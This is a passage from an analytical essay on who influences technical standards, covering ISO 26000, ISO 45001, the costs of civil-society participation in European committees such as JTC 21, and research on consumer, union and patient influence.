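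ISO asked each national standards body to appoint experts from six groups: industry, government, labour, consumers, non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and a mixed category for consultants, researchers and others. ISO guidance (2005) applied the same categories to the national committees that prepared each country's position. The Swedish and Brazilian standards bodies shared the secretariat (ISO, 2013), and a trust fund helped delegates from poorer countries and organisations to travel.

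Representation was most equal in the group that revised the drafts. According to ISO (2008), each category had two experts in the group, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. Labour, consumers and NGOs therefore held half of the 12 category seats. The ILO also took part, under a special agreement it signed with ISO in 2005.

The working group was very large for a standards committee. ISO (2005) counted 225 experts at the first meeting. They came from 43 countries, 21 of them developing, and from 24 international organisations. A meeting in Bangkok later that year drew 350 people from 54 countries (Quality Digest, *ISO lays foundation new social responsibility standard*, 2005). By 2009, 91 countries were represented.

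Although the seats were equal by design, ISO did not fill them equally. In February 2007, the working group had 91 experts and observers from industry and only 25 from labour. More than 50 countries were taking part, so most of them cannot have sent anyone from a union.

In its *Statement of the International Labour Office on ISO/TS/P 289* (2020), the ILO called the design "a half measure" because the national standards bodies stayed in control. Some bodies let each group elect its own representative, while others assigned experts to a group "whether they truly represented that group or not". If a national body had labelled a consultant a consumer expert, that consultant would have counted towards the balance without answering to any consumer organisation.

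The categories also had no votes of their own. The working group proceeded by consensus, and only national bodies voted on the later drafts. In September 2010, they approved the standard by 66 votes to 5, with 11 abstentions. The American and Indian bodies were among those that voted no. The International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC) could not vote, but it publicly supported the text as consistent with the ILO's standards.

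### Whose comments changed the draft

ISO published the comments on its drafts, which it had not done before. Balzarova and Castka (2012), in *Stakeholders’ Influence and Contribution to Social Standards Development*, used them to compare the groups' influence. They checked all 2,052 comments on one working draft against the next draft. They counted a comment as accepted if the new draft adopted all or most of it, or if it significantly influenced the text. They counted it as neutral if the new draft adopted about half of it, or if the comment had not asked for a specific change. Both researchers coded the same random fifth of the comments and largely agreed, with a reliability score of 0.89.

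| Group | Members, February 2007 | Comments | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 91 | 683 | 186 (27%) | 131 (19%) |
| Government | 67 | 201 | 47 (23%) | 38 (19%) |
| Consumers | 41 | 250 | 74 (30%) | 60 (24%) |
| Labour | 25 | 89 | 25 (28%) | 16 (18%) |
| NGOs | 63 | 264 | 65 (25%) | 38 (14%) |
| Consultants, researchers and others | 77 | 236 | 69 (29%) | 47 (20%) |

The drafters treated the groups' comments about equally. Industry's comments fared no better than labour's, and NGOs had the smallest share rejected. But industry sent nearly eight times as many comments as labour, with less than four times as many people. Balzarova and Castka concluded that this volume made industry the most influential group.

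That conclusion depends on counting every comment equally. More than half of the comments were about making the text clearer, shorter or more useful, and a request to remove a repetition counted as much as a request for independent checks on companies. A comment that merely supported existing text counted as accepted if the text stayed, so a group could score well by approving of the draft without changing it.

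The study covers a single draft and leaves out what delegates said in meetings. It also misses later reversals, because many of the outside guidelines that drafters left out at this stage appeared in the final standard. The groups were not always united, and industry split almost evenly between three versions of the opening clause. Tamm Hallström and Ruwet (2007), in *How are the contents of multi-stakeholder standards shaped?*, had warned of the danger of using these categories as analytical tools.

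The disputes over particular clauses are better evidence of influence than the totals. NGOs wanted the standard to cover how organisations govern themselves, while industry argued that national laws already regulated this and the standard might contradict them. The NGOs won, and governance became one of the standard's seven core subjects. One industry commenter asked for a statement that the standard "has no relation with legal compliance". The next draft instead made respect for the rule of law a fundamental principle. Labour and consumer groups also got most of what they asked for in the sections on their own subjects.

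Consumer groups repeatedly raised certification, which industry opposed, and lost the argument. This may explain why they had both the highest share of comments accepted and the highest share rejected.

An organisation could also benefit from taking part even if it didn't change the standard's text. Balzarova and Castka cite research by Kristina Tamm Hallström and Magnus Boström, which found that some participants used standards work to gain knowledge, credibility and legitimacy. Some delegates to the ISO 26000 working group tried to get their own organisation's guidelines listed in the standard, which would have made those guidelines better known.

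### Why labour did well with so few people

Unions at first opposed an ISO standard on social responsibility, and they joined the committee mainly to defend what they had already won elsewhere. Other groups vastly outnumbered them. Yet ISO 26000 protects workers more widely and strongly than other leading social responsibility guidelines, according to Wood's (2018) *Interactive Strategies for Advancing Marginalized Actors in Transnational Governance Contests*.

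Wood attributes this to the ILO. ISO had little standing on social questions, and the ILO's support could give it some. Unions alone could not have made ISO accept their demands, but ISO could not easily do without the ILO. When labour delegates wanted the draft to follow ILO texts more closely, they could point to the 2005 agreement between the two organisations.

This explanation fits the numbers better than the allocation of seats does. Labour was the smallest group and sent the fewest comments, so it should have done worst if seats had been decisive. The seats still mattered, because someone had to be present to notice when a draft departed from an ILO convention.

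The ILO's support also limited what labour could gain. The agency said in 2020 that the content of ISO 26000 was "almost entirely" based on existing international agreements. Labour had mostly persuaded a private body to repeat commitments that governments, employers and unions had already made. This was useful because companies might otherwise have pointed to a weaker ISO text, but it gave workers few new protections.

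### What agreement cost

ISO dropped the idea of making ISO 26000 certifiable during the preparations, after finding that the interested groups disagreed about it. Certification would have allowed an independent auditor to check a company against the standard, and a customer to demand the certificate before signing a contract. When consumer delegates later asked for certification in the working group, the other delegates could reject the request as contrary to what everyone had agreed.

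The concession benefited industry, but Balzarova and Castka say that ruling out certification also attracted participants who would not usually have joined, such as NGOs. A certifiable standard might have had stricter requirements but been written by a less representative committee.

Companies arguably accepted the strong language because it did not bind them. Some still objected, and one industry comment proposed replacing "should" with "could". In *Power and Institutions in Global Standardization*, Bres and Raufflet (2011) stress the role of ambiguity in establishing new standards of this kind. Balzarova and Castka urged policymakers to be cautious about supporting broad guidance that nobody can certify, because it was unclear whether such guidance could bring about social change.

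Opponents of ISO 26000 would have had little reason to fight the text if it had been worthless. Industry resisted the clauses on governance and the law, although both were voluntary. Reuters Events reported that in early 2009 China used its embassies to urge national standards bodies to block the draft. About two thirds of the national delegations voted the other way. Companies and governments evidently expected that campaigners, buyers or courts might use the standard against them.

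There is much less evidence that ISO 26000 changed what organisations do. IIED, a research institute that took part in the process, says in *Standards for change?* that the standard has limited appeal to many companies and that its adoption is hard to measure. Organisations can't be certified to it, so there are no certificates to count. IIED sees the standard's main achievement as legitimising a broader idea of corporate responsibility that includes people other than shareholders. That is plausible, but companies and governments were moving in the same direction for other reasons, including the UN's work on business and human rights.

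The seats therefore seem to have helped public-interest groups get clauses into the text that industry opposed, but only after ISO had removed the question on which industry had the most to lose. The seats also did not amount to a public mandate. Hahn and Weidtmann (2016), in *Transnational governance, deliberative democracy, and the legitimacy of ISO 26000*, point out that private rule-making across borders cannot get its legitimacy from elections as a national democracy does. They turn to theories of democracy based on discussion, in which legitimacy depends more on whether the affected groups were heard and answered. The drafting of ISO 26000 met that test fairly well, because anyone could read the comments and see what the drafters had done with them.

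### A safety standard without reserved seats

ISO's first attempt at a workplace safety management standard had failed in a vote of national bodies. In IndustriALL's *ISO Health And Safety Grab Voted Down*, a union federation welcomed the result and complained that ISO, unlike the ILO, "excludes organised labour". BSI, the British standards body, revived the idea in 2013. A message to ISO members, included in ISHN's *International Labor Organization expresses concerns with an ISO occupational health and safety*, gave the success of ISO 26000 as one reason to try again. But ISO did not reuse the six stakeholder categories from ISO 26000.

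The ILO objected in a letter in February 2013. Unions and the International Organisation of Employers also opposed the project, according to ETUC's *Trade Union Guide ISO 45001* (2018). They argued that governments, employers and unions should write safety rules together through the ILO. The unions also worried that an employer might show an inspector a certificate as evidence of obeying the law.

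When ISO went ahead, the ILO signed a new agreement with it in 2013. Standards that touched on the ILO's work had to "respect and support" international labour standards, which would prevail in any conflict. The ILO was also to have an effective part in the drafting. The conditions were much the same as in 2005, but unions soon complained that ISO had not kept to them.

PSI, a global federation of public service unions, said the committee was overriding the ILO, especially on workers' right to elect their own representatives. The ILO's delegates could not cover all the task groups meeting at the same time, and ISO's editors could change the meaning of a passage without explanation. PSI thought the ILO might have to withdraw. The agreement was a pilot, which the ILO had renewed for a year in 2014. The ILO's governing body was due to decide in March 2015 whether to continue it.

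### Two failed votes

Without seats of their own, unions lobbied the national bodies that could vote. In October 2014, 17 of 47 national bodies rejected the committee's draft and only 11 approved it without comments, leaving it short of the two-thirds majority it needed. The European Trade Union Institute called this "a battle won by the unions", as quoted in ISHN's *European unions say proposed OSH standard would scapegoat workers* (2014). The ITUC had warned that the draft could create a system for blaming workers for accidents while giving them little say in prevention.

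ISO's members voted on the next draft in 2016. ETUC (2016) asked its member unions to contact their national standards bodies, gave them a template for comments and encouraged them to join the national committees. EUROGIP's *Negative vote on the ISO 45001 draft standard* (2016) reported that 28 per cent of the votes in May were against the draft, above the 25 per cent limit. France, Germany, Italy, Australia, Canada and the United States voted no.

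Unions probably contributed to both defeats, but they were not the only cause. Employers' organisations also disliked the project, and a national body might have voted no because it found the text too demanding or badly written. The timing does fit the unions' account, since each vote followed a campaign for rejection.

According to EUROGIP, the committee had to deal with about 3,000 comments after the second defeat, and a new subgroup of 11 experts and the group leaders had to propose how to handle them. National bodies approved a revised text in January 2018, and ISO published it in March.

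| What unions or the ILO wanted | What ISO 45001 contains |
|---|---|
| Compliance with national law as a minimum objective | Employers must commit to obeying the law and have a process for checking that they do |
| Recognition of joint safety committees | Employers must support setting one up, but need not have one |
| A clear distinction between consulting workers and letting them take part in decisions | Separate definitions and separate lists of subjects for each |
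| A right to refuse dangerous work without punishment | Employers must tell workers that they can leave work they believe is an imminent and serious danger, and how they are protected if they do |
| Free protective equipment | No requirement |

In its guide to the standard, ETUC acknowledged that the text changed considerably during drafting, especially on leadership and workers' participation. It called much of the material on participation positive and said it could help in countries where employers do not usually involve their workers. It also complained that the standard did not mention unions or require free training. EU law already makes employers pay for training and equipment, so these gaps matter most to workers in countries with weaker laws.

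Unions did best on procedures and worst on demands that would cost every employer money. *L’OIT face au développement de normes volontaires* (Gasnier, 2019) offers a further explanation, based on archives and interviews at the ILO and ISO. The ILO wanted the standard to promote its conventions, but was constrained by ISO's rules on consensus and its principle that standards should not create barriers to trade. A requirement that goes beyond some countries' laws is easier to oppose on those grounds.

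Certification gives employers a reason to meet the standard's requirements. But auditors concentrate on the management system, not on how well it protects people, and ETUC feared that employers would work towards the certificate instead of reducing risks. A company could fully document its consultation meetings and still ignore what workers said in them.

### What the comparison can and cannot explain

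Workers got stronger language in ISO 26000 than in ISO 45001, but the allocation of committee seats was not the only difference between the two projects. Employers had more reason to resist each clause of ISO 45001, because it set requirements that an auditor could check, while ISO 26000 was guidance. The agreement with the ILO cannot explain the stronger language by itself, since ISO signed one for each project. ISO probably needed the ILO less for ISO 45001, because it had already published a standard on a social subject and could start from a British safety standard that many employers were using.

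Reserved seats would not have resolved the most basic objection either, which is to a private organisation dealing with political, social and legal questions. *ISO 45001 and controversial transnational private regulation for occupational health and safety* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and Ibarloza, 2020) reports serious concern about this, based on interviews with people involved in the standard and the committee's internal documents. It adds that ISO 26000 had raised similar concerns despite its broader committee.

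ISO 45001 became a European standard in 2023 with no change in content, according to the Belgian safety institute Prevent. In ISO, 82 national bodies now take part in the committee responsible for it, and a working group is revising the text.

The pilot agreement did not lead to a lasting partnership between ISO and the ILO. In 2020, the French standards body proposed revising ISO 26000 and adding further standards on social responsibility. The ILO, which had encouraged national bodies to vote for the original, urged them to reject the proposal. It expected ISO to use an ordinary committee, in which only national bodies could be members, and feared that the new text would undo what the six groups had agreed.

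## What taking part costs and who can afford it

A trust fund helped some delegates travel to the ISO 26000 meetings, but industry still sent more than three times as many people as labour. On most committees, experts need an employer that will pay for their time. A company can treat the expense as an investment because it sells products that have to meet the standard, while a union or consumer group sells nothing that would earn the money back. ETUC calls this business model "pay to play" in its part of the slides for CEN-CENELEC committee officers.

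### What the money goes on

Developing one European standard cost between €780,000 and €1 million in 2020, according to a study by the consultancy EY for the European Commission. The European employers' lobby group BusinessEurope (2024) cites the study in a paper on reforming the system. EY also estimated that more than 155,000 experts take part in the work of the European standards bodies, and valued their time at €2.5 billion, or about €16,000 per expert, apparently for one year. The standards bodies themselves estimated that industry experts spend much less, a little over €900 million a year, according to the European Commission's *Standardisation* web page. The two estimates cover slightly different groups of people, but the size of the gap suggests that nobody keeps proper accounts of this spending.

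Fees are the most visible cost. The Annex III organisations can join any CEN or CENELEC committee, but a national charity usually has to go through its national standards body, which may charge for membership. Terms differ between countries, so there is no standard European fee. The EU's advisory committee of employers, workers and other groups summarised a March 2026 hearing where one complaint was that fees keep non-commercial organisations out (EESC, 2026). CEN reported that Bulgaria's standards body invited the country's best-known consumer organisation to join in 2025, but the organisation declined for lack of money. ANEC and BEUC want national participation to be free for civil society.

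A participant's travel costs depend on where the committee meets and whether someone else pays. The UK government covers travel and accommodation for BSI's network of 50 consumer representatives. Few other countries seem to have anything similar, although Austria set up a publicly backed agency in 2023 to represent consumers and people with disabilities in standards work.

The cost of technical tests varies too much for an average to be useful, but few public-interest groups can pay for their own. The manufacturers of window blinds could commission research, while ECOS needed EU money to get test data on propane. In JTC 21, a delegate who wants a limit on how much a hiring program's error rates may differ between men and women has to show that companies can meet it. A company can test its own software, but a consumer group would first need access to the software, suitable data and an engineer.

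These costs continue for years. A harmonised standard takes 6.1 years on average from the Commission's request to its citation in the Official Journal, including 3.2 years for the standards bodies to develop the text, according to Commission evaluation figures quoted by ANEC (2025). Before joining a committee, ETUC asks whether it can afford to stay for several years.

### How far the EU grants stretch

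The average yearly grants that the European Commission reported to the ombudsman cover all of the Annex III organisations' standards work, of which AI is only a small part. CEN's report for 2025 lists how many of its technical bodies each organisation followed.

| Organisation | Average yearly EU grant | Technical bodies followed in 2025 | Grant per body |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC (consumers) | €1.37 million | 215 | €6,400 |
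| ECOS (environment) | €833,000 | 236 | €3,500 |
| ETUC (workers) | €366,000 | 58 | €6,300 |
| SBS (small firms) | €1.65 million | 212 | €7,800 |

If a specialist costs €100,000 a year including overheads and works 1,600 hours, €6,300 pays for about 100 hours and ECOS's €3,500 pays for 56. These figures are too high in one respect, because CEN's count leaves out the committees that belong to CENELEC alone and those of ISO and IEC, and the grants also have to cover policy work, publicity and reports to the Commission. But some of the bodies rarely meet, and the organisations have other income. ANEC has raised €1.4 million from other sources since 2017, and its national members contribute in kind.

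The four grants total €4.2 million, less than 0.2 per cent of what EY estimates all experts' time is worth. The Commission says that its funding for the four organisations grew between 2015 and 2023. ANEC says that its EU funding in 2025 was about €400,000 lower in real terms than in 2007, while its work had expanded. Both statements can be true because they start from different years and ANEC adjusts for inflation.

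### What a year in JTC 21 would cost

No published figure shows how many hours taking part in JTC 21 requires, so any estimate rests on assumptions. The estimate below is for one person who follows all five working groups for a year.

| Task | Assumption | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Working group meetings | Five groups, two hours a week each, 40 weeks | 400 |
| Reading, drafting and consulting members | Two hours for every hour of meetings | 800 |
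| Plenary meetings | Two a year, three eight-hour days each with travel | 48 |
| Inclusiveness task group | Twelve meetings of two hours | 24 |
| Public enquiries | Four drafts, three eight-hour days each | 96 |
| Total | | 1,368 |

Only the number of groups and the monthly task group meetings are documented. The three days for each enquiry draft are close to the 2.83 days the Commission's outside consultants spent assessing a draft standard in 2019.

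With a working year of 1,600 hours, the total is 0.86 of a full-time post. At €100,000 for a full post and €1,000 for each of two trips, taking part would cost about €87,500. If the groups met every other week, half a post would be enough. If each group met twice a week because it was working on several standards, the job would take 1.6 posts.

At the middle estimate, covering JTC 21 thoroughly would take almost a quarter of ETUC's grant and almost a quarter of its standards staff's time (it has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff for standards). JTC 21 is one of 21 technical committees that ETUC followed, by CEN's count. Covering all of them as thoroughly would cost about €1.8 million, five times the grant. Most of the others are probably less demanding, but ETUC would still have to neglect some of them if it covered JTC 21 properly.

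A company that sent one expert to each of the five working groups would need the same number of hours in total, but each expert would spend only about 240 hours a year, or 15 per cent of their working time. That is close to the share implied by EY's €16,000 per expert, although both figures are rough. The company's five experts can cover parallel meetings, and each needs to master only one subject, while a lone union delegate has to learn all five. The experts can also spend the rest of the year working on the products the standard will cover.

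The company can also afford it more easily. For a firm with sales of €1 billion, €87,500 is less than 0.01 per cent of revenue, and influencing a single clause may recover the whole year's cost. BusinessEurope gives the example of a company that spent an extra €83,000 and 680 hours on a single project because the harmonised standard for the product had fallen behind the technology.

ANEC has experts in all the JTC 21 working groups, but it told the Commission in July 2025 that its resources made it difficult or impossible to take part as effectively as multinationals do, even with dedicated outside funding. It also has to support its members in their national committees.

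### What the Commission's evaluation found

In June 2025, the Commission published an evaluation of the 2012 regulation. The supporting study, Bianchini and Gori's *Evaluation study of the regulation (EU) 1025/2012 on European standardisation* (2025), drew on existing documents, a public consultation, surveys, interviews and a workshop. Like the interviews with JTC 21 experts, these methods are better for learning what obstacles people experience than for determining whether anyone changed a standard.

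The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) concludes that the regulation was "moderately effective" in increasing participation by small firms and civil society. It adds that these groups often lack the money, staff and skills for long and complex projects, and that their real impact is "often considered limited". The full evaluation, as ANEC quotes it, found that the Annex III organisations "do not always perceive their participation as leading to effective results".

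The Commission also told the ombudsman that, according to the evaluation, EU funding "mostly offset" the costs of the Annex III organisations. But those costs include only the work the organisations could afford to do. If ETUC stays out of a committee because it can't pay an expert, its costs don't rise, and the grant appears to cover them. A better test would be how many relevant committees the organisations had to turn down, but the executive summary doesn't include that number.

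The evaluation described the costs of expert participation as significant but had little solid information about them. Its finding that the regulation's benefits outweigh its costs relied on consultations, surveys and interviews. The remaining obstacles listed by the Commission included the length of projects, the way standards bodies are governed and uneven participation at national level.

### Why international work costs more

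As of June 2023, 34 per cent of CEN's standards and 74 per cent of CENELEC's had originated in ISO or IEC, so consumer delegates in other committees often face the same late start as those in JTC 21.

A working group of the EU's High-Level Forum on standardisation, led by ECOS, examined this problem in *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (ECOS, 2025). Participants included the other Annex III organisations, CEN, CENELEC, Ireland and Sweden. They compared the rules of the European and international standards bodies, counted the Annex III organisations' formal links with ISO and IEC, and drew on their own experience. ECOS and its allies had an interest in showing that access was poor, but the standards bodies helped write the report, so its account of the rules is probably fair. The report did not try to measure influence on particular standards.

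Consumer interests made up less than 1 per cent of the stakeholders recorded in ISO's technical bodies, according to an internal ISO assessment from 2024. International committees had rejected applications from ETUC, SBS and ECOS. Abstentions by European national bodies had made rejection more likely, so the working group asked them to vote in favour. The rules set no deadline for putting an application to a vote, and some applicants risked missing the main opportunities to comment while they waited.

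In January 2025, ECOS had links with 38 ISO bodies and 13 IEC bodies. ANEC had links with 25 ISO bodies and 7 IEC bodies. ETUC had 14 links with ISO and none with IEC.

The European route is cheaper but often has no effect. When CEN or CENELEC votes on an international draft in parallel with ISO or IEC, ANEC can send comments during the European enquiry, but it can't attend the international meeting where participants decide what to do about them. A company whose employees sit on several national delegations may have someone there to defend its comments.

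Stronger national committees would help, because national bodies choose the delegates to ISO and IEC. The forum found that 57 per cent of Europe's national bodies gave small firms and civil society a permanent place in their governing or advisory structures, while 27 per cent had no such arrangement. The working group could not obtain figures for the technical committees, where members discuss the wording of standards.

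### How a shortage of time affects the text

ETUC joins a project only if the work directly affects workers, an expert is available and the money will last. It has about 14 to 17 active experts for the 58 bodies on CEN's list, or roughly four bodies each. If an expert leaves, a replacement has to take over several projects halfway through and learn why each group rejected earlier proposals. If ETUC never joins a project, the records will show no union objection, which a later reader could mistake for agreement.

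Limited time also restricts what delegates can propose. Writing a clause for a technical standard means defining terms, choosing a threshold, finding a test and answering objections from people who know the product. A delegate with 100 hours a year for a committee can comment on a company's draft but will struggle to write an alternative.

Late comments are easier to reject. Suppose two companies spend a month agreeing on how to record an AI system's errors, and a consumer delegate who missed the meetings then asks for separate records for disabled users. The request may be sensible, but accepting it would reopen the compromise and delay the draft, and the others can reasonably ask why nobody raised it earlier.

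The number of formal opinions reflects the same shortage. In 2025, the four Annex III organisations submitted 57 formal opinions to CEN, of which 15 were unfavourable. Three of them each followed more than 200 bodies, so they must have let many drafts pass without an opinion. They will have had no reason to object to some of those drafts, but they would have had to read them to know that.

The public authority that checks the standards can also run short of money. BusinessEurope complains that the EU's 2021 budget for the consultants who assessed harmonised standards was meant to last until January 2022 but ran out in October 2021, stopping all their assessments. For the AI standards, the Commission relies on its own staff instead.

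### Consultants with undisclosed clients

A small organisation has to choose which participants to spend its time persuading, and this choice is harder when it doesn't know whom they work for. In JTC 21, this is a particular problem with consultants, who don't have to name their clients publicly.

If three consultants oppose a requirement to report errors, they may be speaking from experience with dozens of small firms, or one large company may be paying all three. If one company is paying, a consumer delegate might spend weeks negotiating with consultants who have no authority to compromise, when a call to the company could have settled the matter.

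Consultants have legitimate reasons for discretion. A client may not want competitors to know it is developing a product. Some consultants attend at their own expense to gain knowledge they can sell later, and others may work for public authorities or charities. A consultant can still tell the committee whether someone is paying for their work on a particular standard and, if so, which sector the client is in.

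In its reply to the ombudsman, the Commission repeated Corporate Europe Observatory's demand that consultants disclose their clients, but did not answer it separately.

### Why industry sends so many people

The Commission defends industry's role mainly by arguing that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes specialised knowledge, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. If JTC 21 required a test that developers could not run, the standard would protect nobody, because companies would ignore it and interpret the law themselves.

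Industry also pays most of the cost. BusinessEurope cites an official estimate, made before the 2012 regulation, that companies finance 93 to 95 per cent of standards activity. EY put the EU's share at 0.53 per cent. BusinessEurope adds that many firms benefit from standards they did not help pay for. If companies withdrew their experts, governments would have to replace them at great expense or accept fewer and worse standards. BusinessEurope points out that the Commission consults the Annex III organisations on its plans for new standards, while industry as a whole has no equivalent status.

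These are good reasons to have many engineers on a committee. They are less convincing as a defence of the present imbalance, because companies that know how a product works may not know how it affects people. Workers, for example, know whether they can reach an emergency stop button while wearing gloves. ANEC points out that the authorities who inspect products know which loopholes companies exploit, and it wants more of these authorities to take part. ETUC argues that industry uses its predominant role to shape harmonised standards around market priorities. Another expert from the same company may speed up the drafting but is unlikely to correct this.

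BusinessEurope reasonably asks whether enough participation would mean a public-interest representative on every committee or only on the critical ones. Current funding is too low to cover every committee. On the estimate above, ETUC's whole grant would pay for close work on about four committees as demanding as JTC 21, with almost nothing left for the standards on face masks, machinery and firefighting equipment that it also follows.

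## What larger studies find about public participation and outcomes

If ETUC had five times its present grant, it could follow all its committees closely, but the standards might not change much. Single disputes, such as the one over window blinds, are a poor guide to how often public-interest representatives succeed, because each has its own politics. Researchers have looked for patterns across many standards, companies and government rules, but few set out to study consumer or union delegates. The strongest evidence that affected people can change a committee's decision comes from a randomised trial in health care.

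### Private and government safety standards compared

Private American standards bodies had a reputation for protecting people less well than federal agencies did. In *Setting Safety Standards*, Cheit (1990) tested this on four hazards for which both a private body and an agency had written a standard. Cheit interviewed participants, then judged whether there was credible evidence that each standard's benefits were more than trivial and not far out of proportion to its costs.

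| Hazard | Private standard | Federal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wood stoves | Reasonable (UL) | Too strict (CPSC) |
| Gas space heaters | Reasonable (American Gas Association Laboratories) | Reasonable (CPSC) |
| Explosions in grain elevators | Too lax (NFPA) | Reasonable (Occupational Safety and Health Administration) |
| Fires on aircraft | Too strict (NFPA) | Too strict (Federal Aviation Administration) |

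Only one of the four private standards was too lax, but consumer groups deserve little credit for that because they had little influence in any of the four cases. An engineer from Consumers Union recalled casting the only "no" vote at many meetings. Other participants had their own reasons to want safer products. Insurers pay for fire damage, so their representatives pushed UL to tighten requirements for metal chimneys. Gas companies' employees had to face customers injured by appliances, and makers of dust-control equipment wanted to sell it to grain elevators.

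Having a union on the committee did not predict the result. A grain workers' union had a delegate on the NFPA committee that wrote the lax standard, and the pilots' union was active on the NFPA's aviation committees. The strength of the opposition seems to have mattered more. The grain industry's trade association fought any requirement to clean up dust, but hardly anyone in aviation objected to the cost of more fire extinguishers.

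Government pressure had mixed effects. The gas laboratories made their heater standard much stricter while the CPSC was considering a rule, but they didn't require a sensor that shuts off the heater when oxygen runs low until the CPSC did. The NFPA's grain committee knew a federal rule was coming and still made few changes to its standard. Cheit argues that the laboratories had more to lose, because they earn fees by certifying products against their own standards and lose that business if a government standard takes over. The NFPA's grain standard brought in little money, and the association's own liaison to the committee couldn't name a firm that used it.

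Cheit doubted that rules on balanced membership would improve matters. The rules often covered the group that reviewed a standard but not the engineers who wrote it. The membership categories could also be absurd. For one standard from the Hydraulic Institute, which represents pump makers, the "consumers" included an association of chemical manufacturers. Most of the people Cheit interviewed thought consumer delegates often had little influence, but they took government participants more seriously. The book recommends sending more officials to private committees.

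Four pairs are a small sample, and they exclude the many private standards that have no federal counterpart. Cheit's verdicts also rest on rough estimates of costs and benefits. No committee had a strong consumer delegation, so the comparison cannot show what such a delegation would have achieved.

### Who gets their way in international standards

In *Standards for global markets*, Büthe and Mattli (2010) studied influence in ISO and IEC by surveying standards managers and experts at firms in the United States, Germany, Spain, Sweden and the UK in 2001 and 2002. The firms came from five industries, including medical devices and steel. The survey received 1,385 replies, a response rate of 32 per cent.

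When asked what had helped them change a draft, firms rated involvement, and early involvement in particular, far above any other reason. Seventy-nine per cent of European firms and 73 per cent of American ones called it important or very important. ISO and IEC settle a standard's scope and principles first, and the committee does not normally reopen them unless members reject the draft.

European firms also heard about new projects sooner than American firms. By the public enquiry, the last stage at which a firm could still influence the text, 83 per cent of European firms typically knew about a standard that affected them, compared with less than 70 per cent of American firms. Most European countries have a single national body that passes information on, whereas hundreds of American organisations compete and tend to share what they know only with their members. After allowing for differences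 such as exports and the cost of adapting to a new standard, Büthe and Mattli found that a European firm was about 7 percentage points more likely than an American one to take part "often", and that a firm's size made no difference.

That last result may not apply to small organisations outside industry, because Büthe and Mattli did not survey consumer groups or unions. Every firm in the sample had products to sell and so a commercial reason to pay for taking part. The study also relied on firms' own reports of their success, and a firm may take part more often because it already expects to win.

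The wider research project covered more than 2,000 firms and over 200 interviews. In The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli conclude that a country's participants need to learn about a standards project early and present a single position. Early notice would help a consumer group too. But a single national position could hurt the group, because if it loses the argument at home, its country's delegation may not mention the disagreement abroad.

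Two other studies of ISO measured who takes part but not whose positions prevail. Morikawa and Morrison (2004), in *Who Develops ISO Standards?*, reported that rich countries, especially in Western Europe, dominated ISO's work. Bjørkholt (2025), in *The Politics of International Standardization*, used a new database of ISO's committees and found that they drew on a wider range of regions and sectors when they produced "societal" standards, on subjects such as sustainability and personnel management, than when they produced standards for physical things. The analysis controlled for lasting differences between committees and for changes over time that affected all of them.

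ISO may need broader participation on these subjects because technical expertise gives it less authority there, but a more diverse committee does not necessarily write different clauses. The StanDat database covers standards, committee membership, ISO's history and certificates, but not comments or votes. Extending Balzarova and Castka's count of accepted comments from ISO 26000 to hundreds of standards would therefore require collecting the comments separately.

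### Whose comments change government rules

The effect of public participation is easier to study in American rule-making, because federal agencies publish their proposals, the comments and the final rules. Yackee and Yackee analysed over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that businesses had an important influence on the final rules and other commenters did not. Business had more influence when it submitted a larger share of the comments.

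This result contradicted earlier studies, but a larger study later found a similar pattern in the White House budget office's review, which many federal rules go through before they take effect. Interest groups can lobby the office during this review. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examined more than 1,500 reviewed rules. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups had lobbied, but not when only public-interest groups had. The two studies share an author, Susan Yackee, so they are not fully independent.

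A change after a meeting also doesn't prove the lobbyists caused it, since the office may already have disliked the rule. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* treats the findings as evidence that the review weakens public protections. The center campaigns for stronger regulation, but it points out that businesses usually ask for weaker rules, which could explain why a cost-conscious budget office listens to them.

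The political scientist Maraam Dwidar found that agencies change their rules in response to interest groups' comments, especially when the comments come from a coalition of different kinds of organisations, according to the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. A consumer group might therefore have more influence if it comments jointly with insurers or small firms. However, such a coalition could also succeed because its members chose a demand that few people opposed. Dwidar and Thomas (2024) still described interest groups' influence on agency policymaking as under-studied.

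Standards committees differ from agencies in ways that probably favour business further. On a standards committee, companies both comment on the draft and help decide what happens to the comments. The officials who decide on a federal rule do not sell the products it covers, and a court can make them explain why they ignored a comment. Yet industry's comments on the ISO 26000 standard fared no better than other groups', perhaps because the standard was only guidance. The studies of agencies therefore suggest that business has an advantage on committees, but they do not show how large it would be.

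### A randomised trial with patients

Any comparison of existing committees is weakened by the possibility that those that invite the public were already more willing to listen. *Involving patients in setting priorities for healthcare improvement* (Boivin, Lehoux and colleagues, 2014) avoided this problem by assigning communities at random. The health authority in Abitibi-Témiscamingue, a region of Quebec, required each of its six local health centres to choose priorities for improving chronic disease care. Patients joined the professionals in three communities, and professionals decided alone in the other three.

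The trial involved 83 patients and 89 professionals. It began with a one-day meeting in every community, where patients described their care and each voted for five priorities from a list of 37. The researchers then drew lots to choose three communities for patient involvement. In those three, the professionals saw the results of the patients' vote and spent two days deliberating with five or six of the patients. In the other three, the professionals deliberated for two days without seeing the vote. Expert moderators ran the meetings in both groups.

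The main outcome was how closely patients' and professionals' rankings agreed, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patients | 0.27 | 0.69 | +0.42 |
| Professionals alone | 0.18 | 0.19 | +0.01 |

Boivin and colleagues report this as a 41 per cent increase in agreement, but the figure is the difference between the two changes, 0.41 points on the scale. It does not mean that agreement rose by 41 per cent. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.12 to 0.58, so the effect could be modest or very large.

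Both patients and professionals changed their priorities, so agreement did not rise simply because patients gave in. Professionals who deliberated with patients gave more weight to prompt appointments, which were the patients' second highest priority but were not chosen by any of the professionals who deliberated without patients. Patients came to favour support for self-care, as the professionals did, and dropped respect and empathy as priorities, which few professionals had backed. The communities with patients put more emphasis on access to care and patients' part in decisions, while professionals on their own favoured fewer emergency visits and better technical treatment of single diseases.

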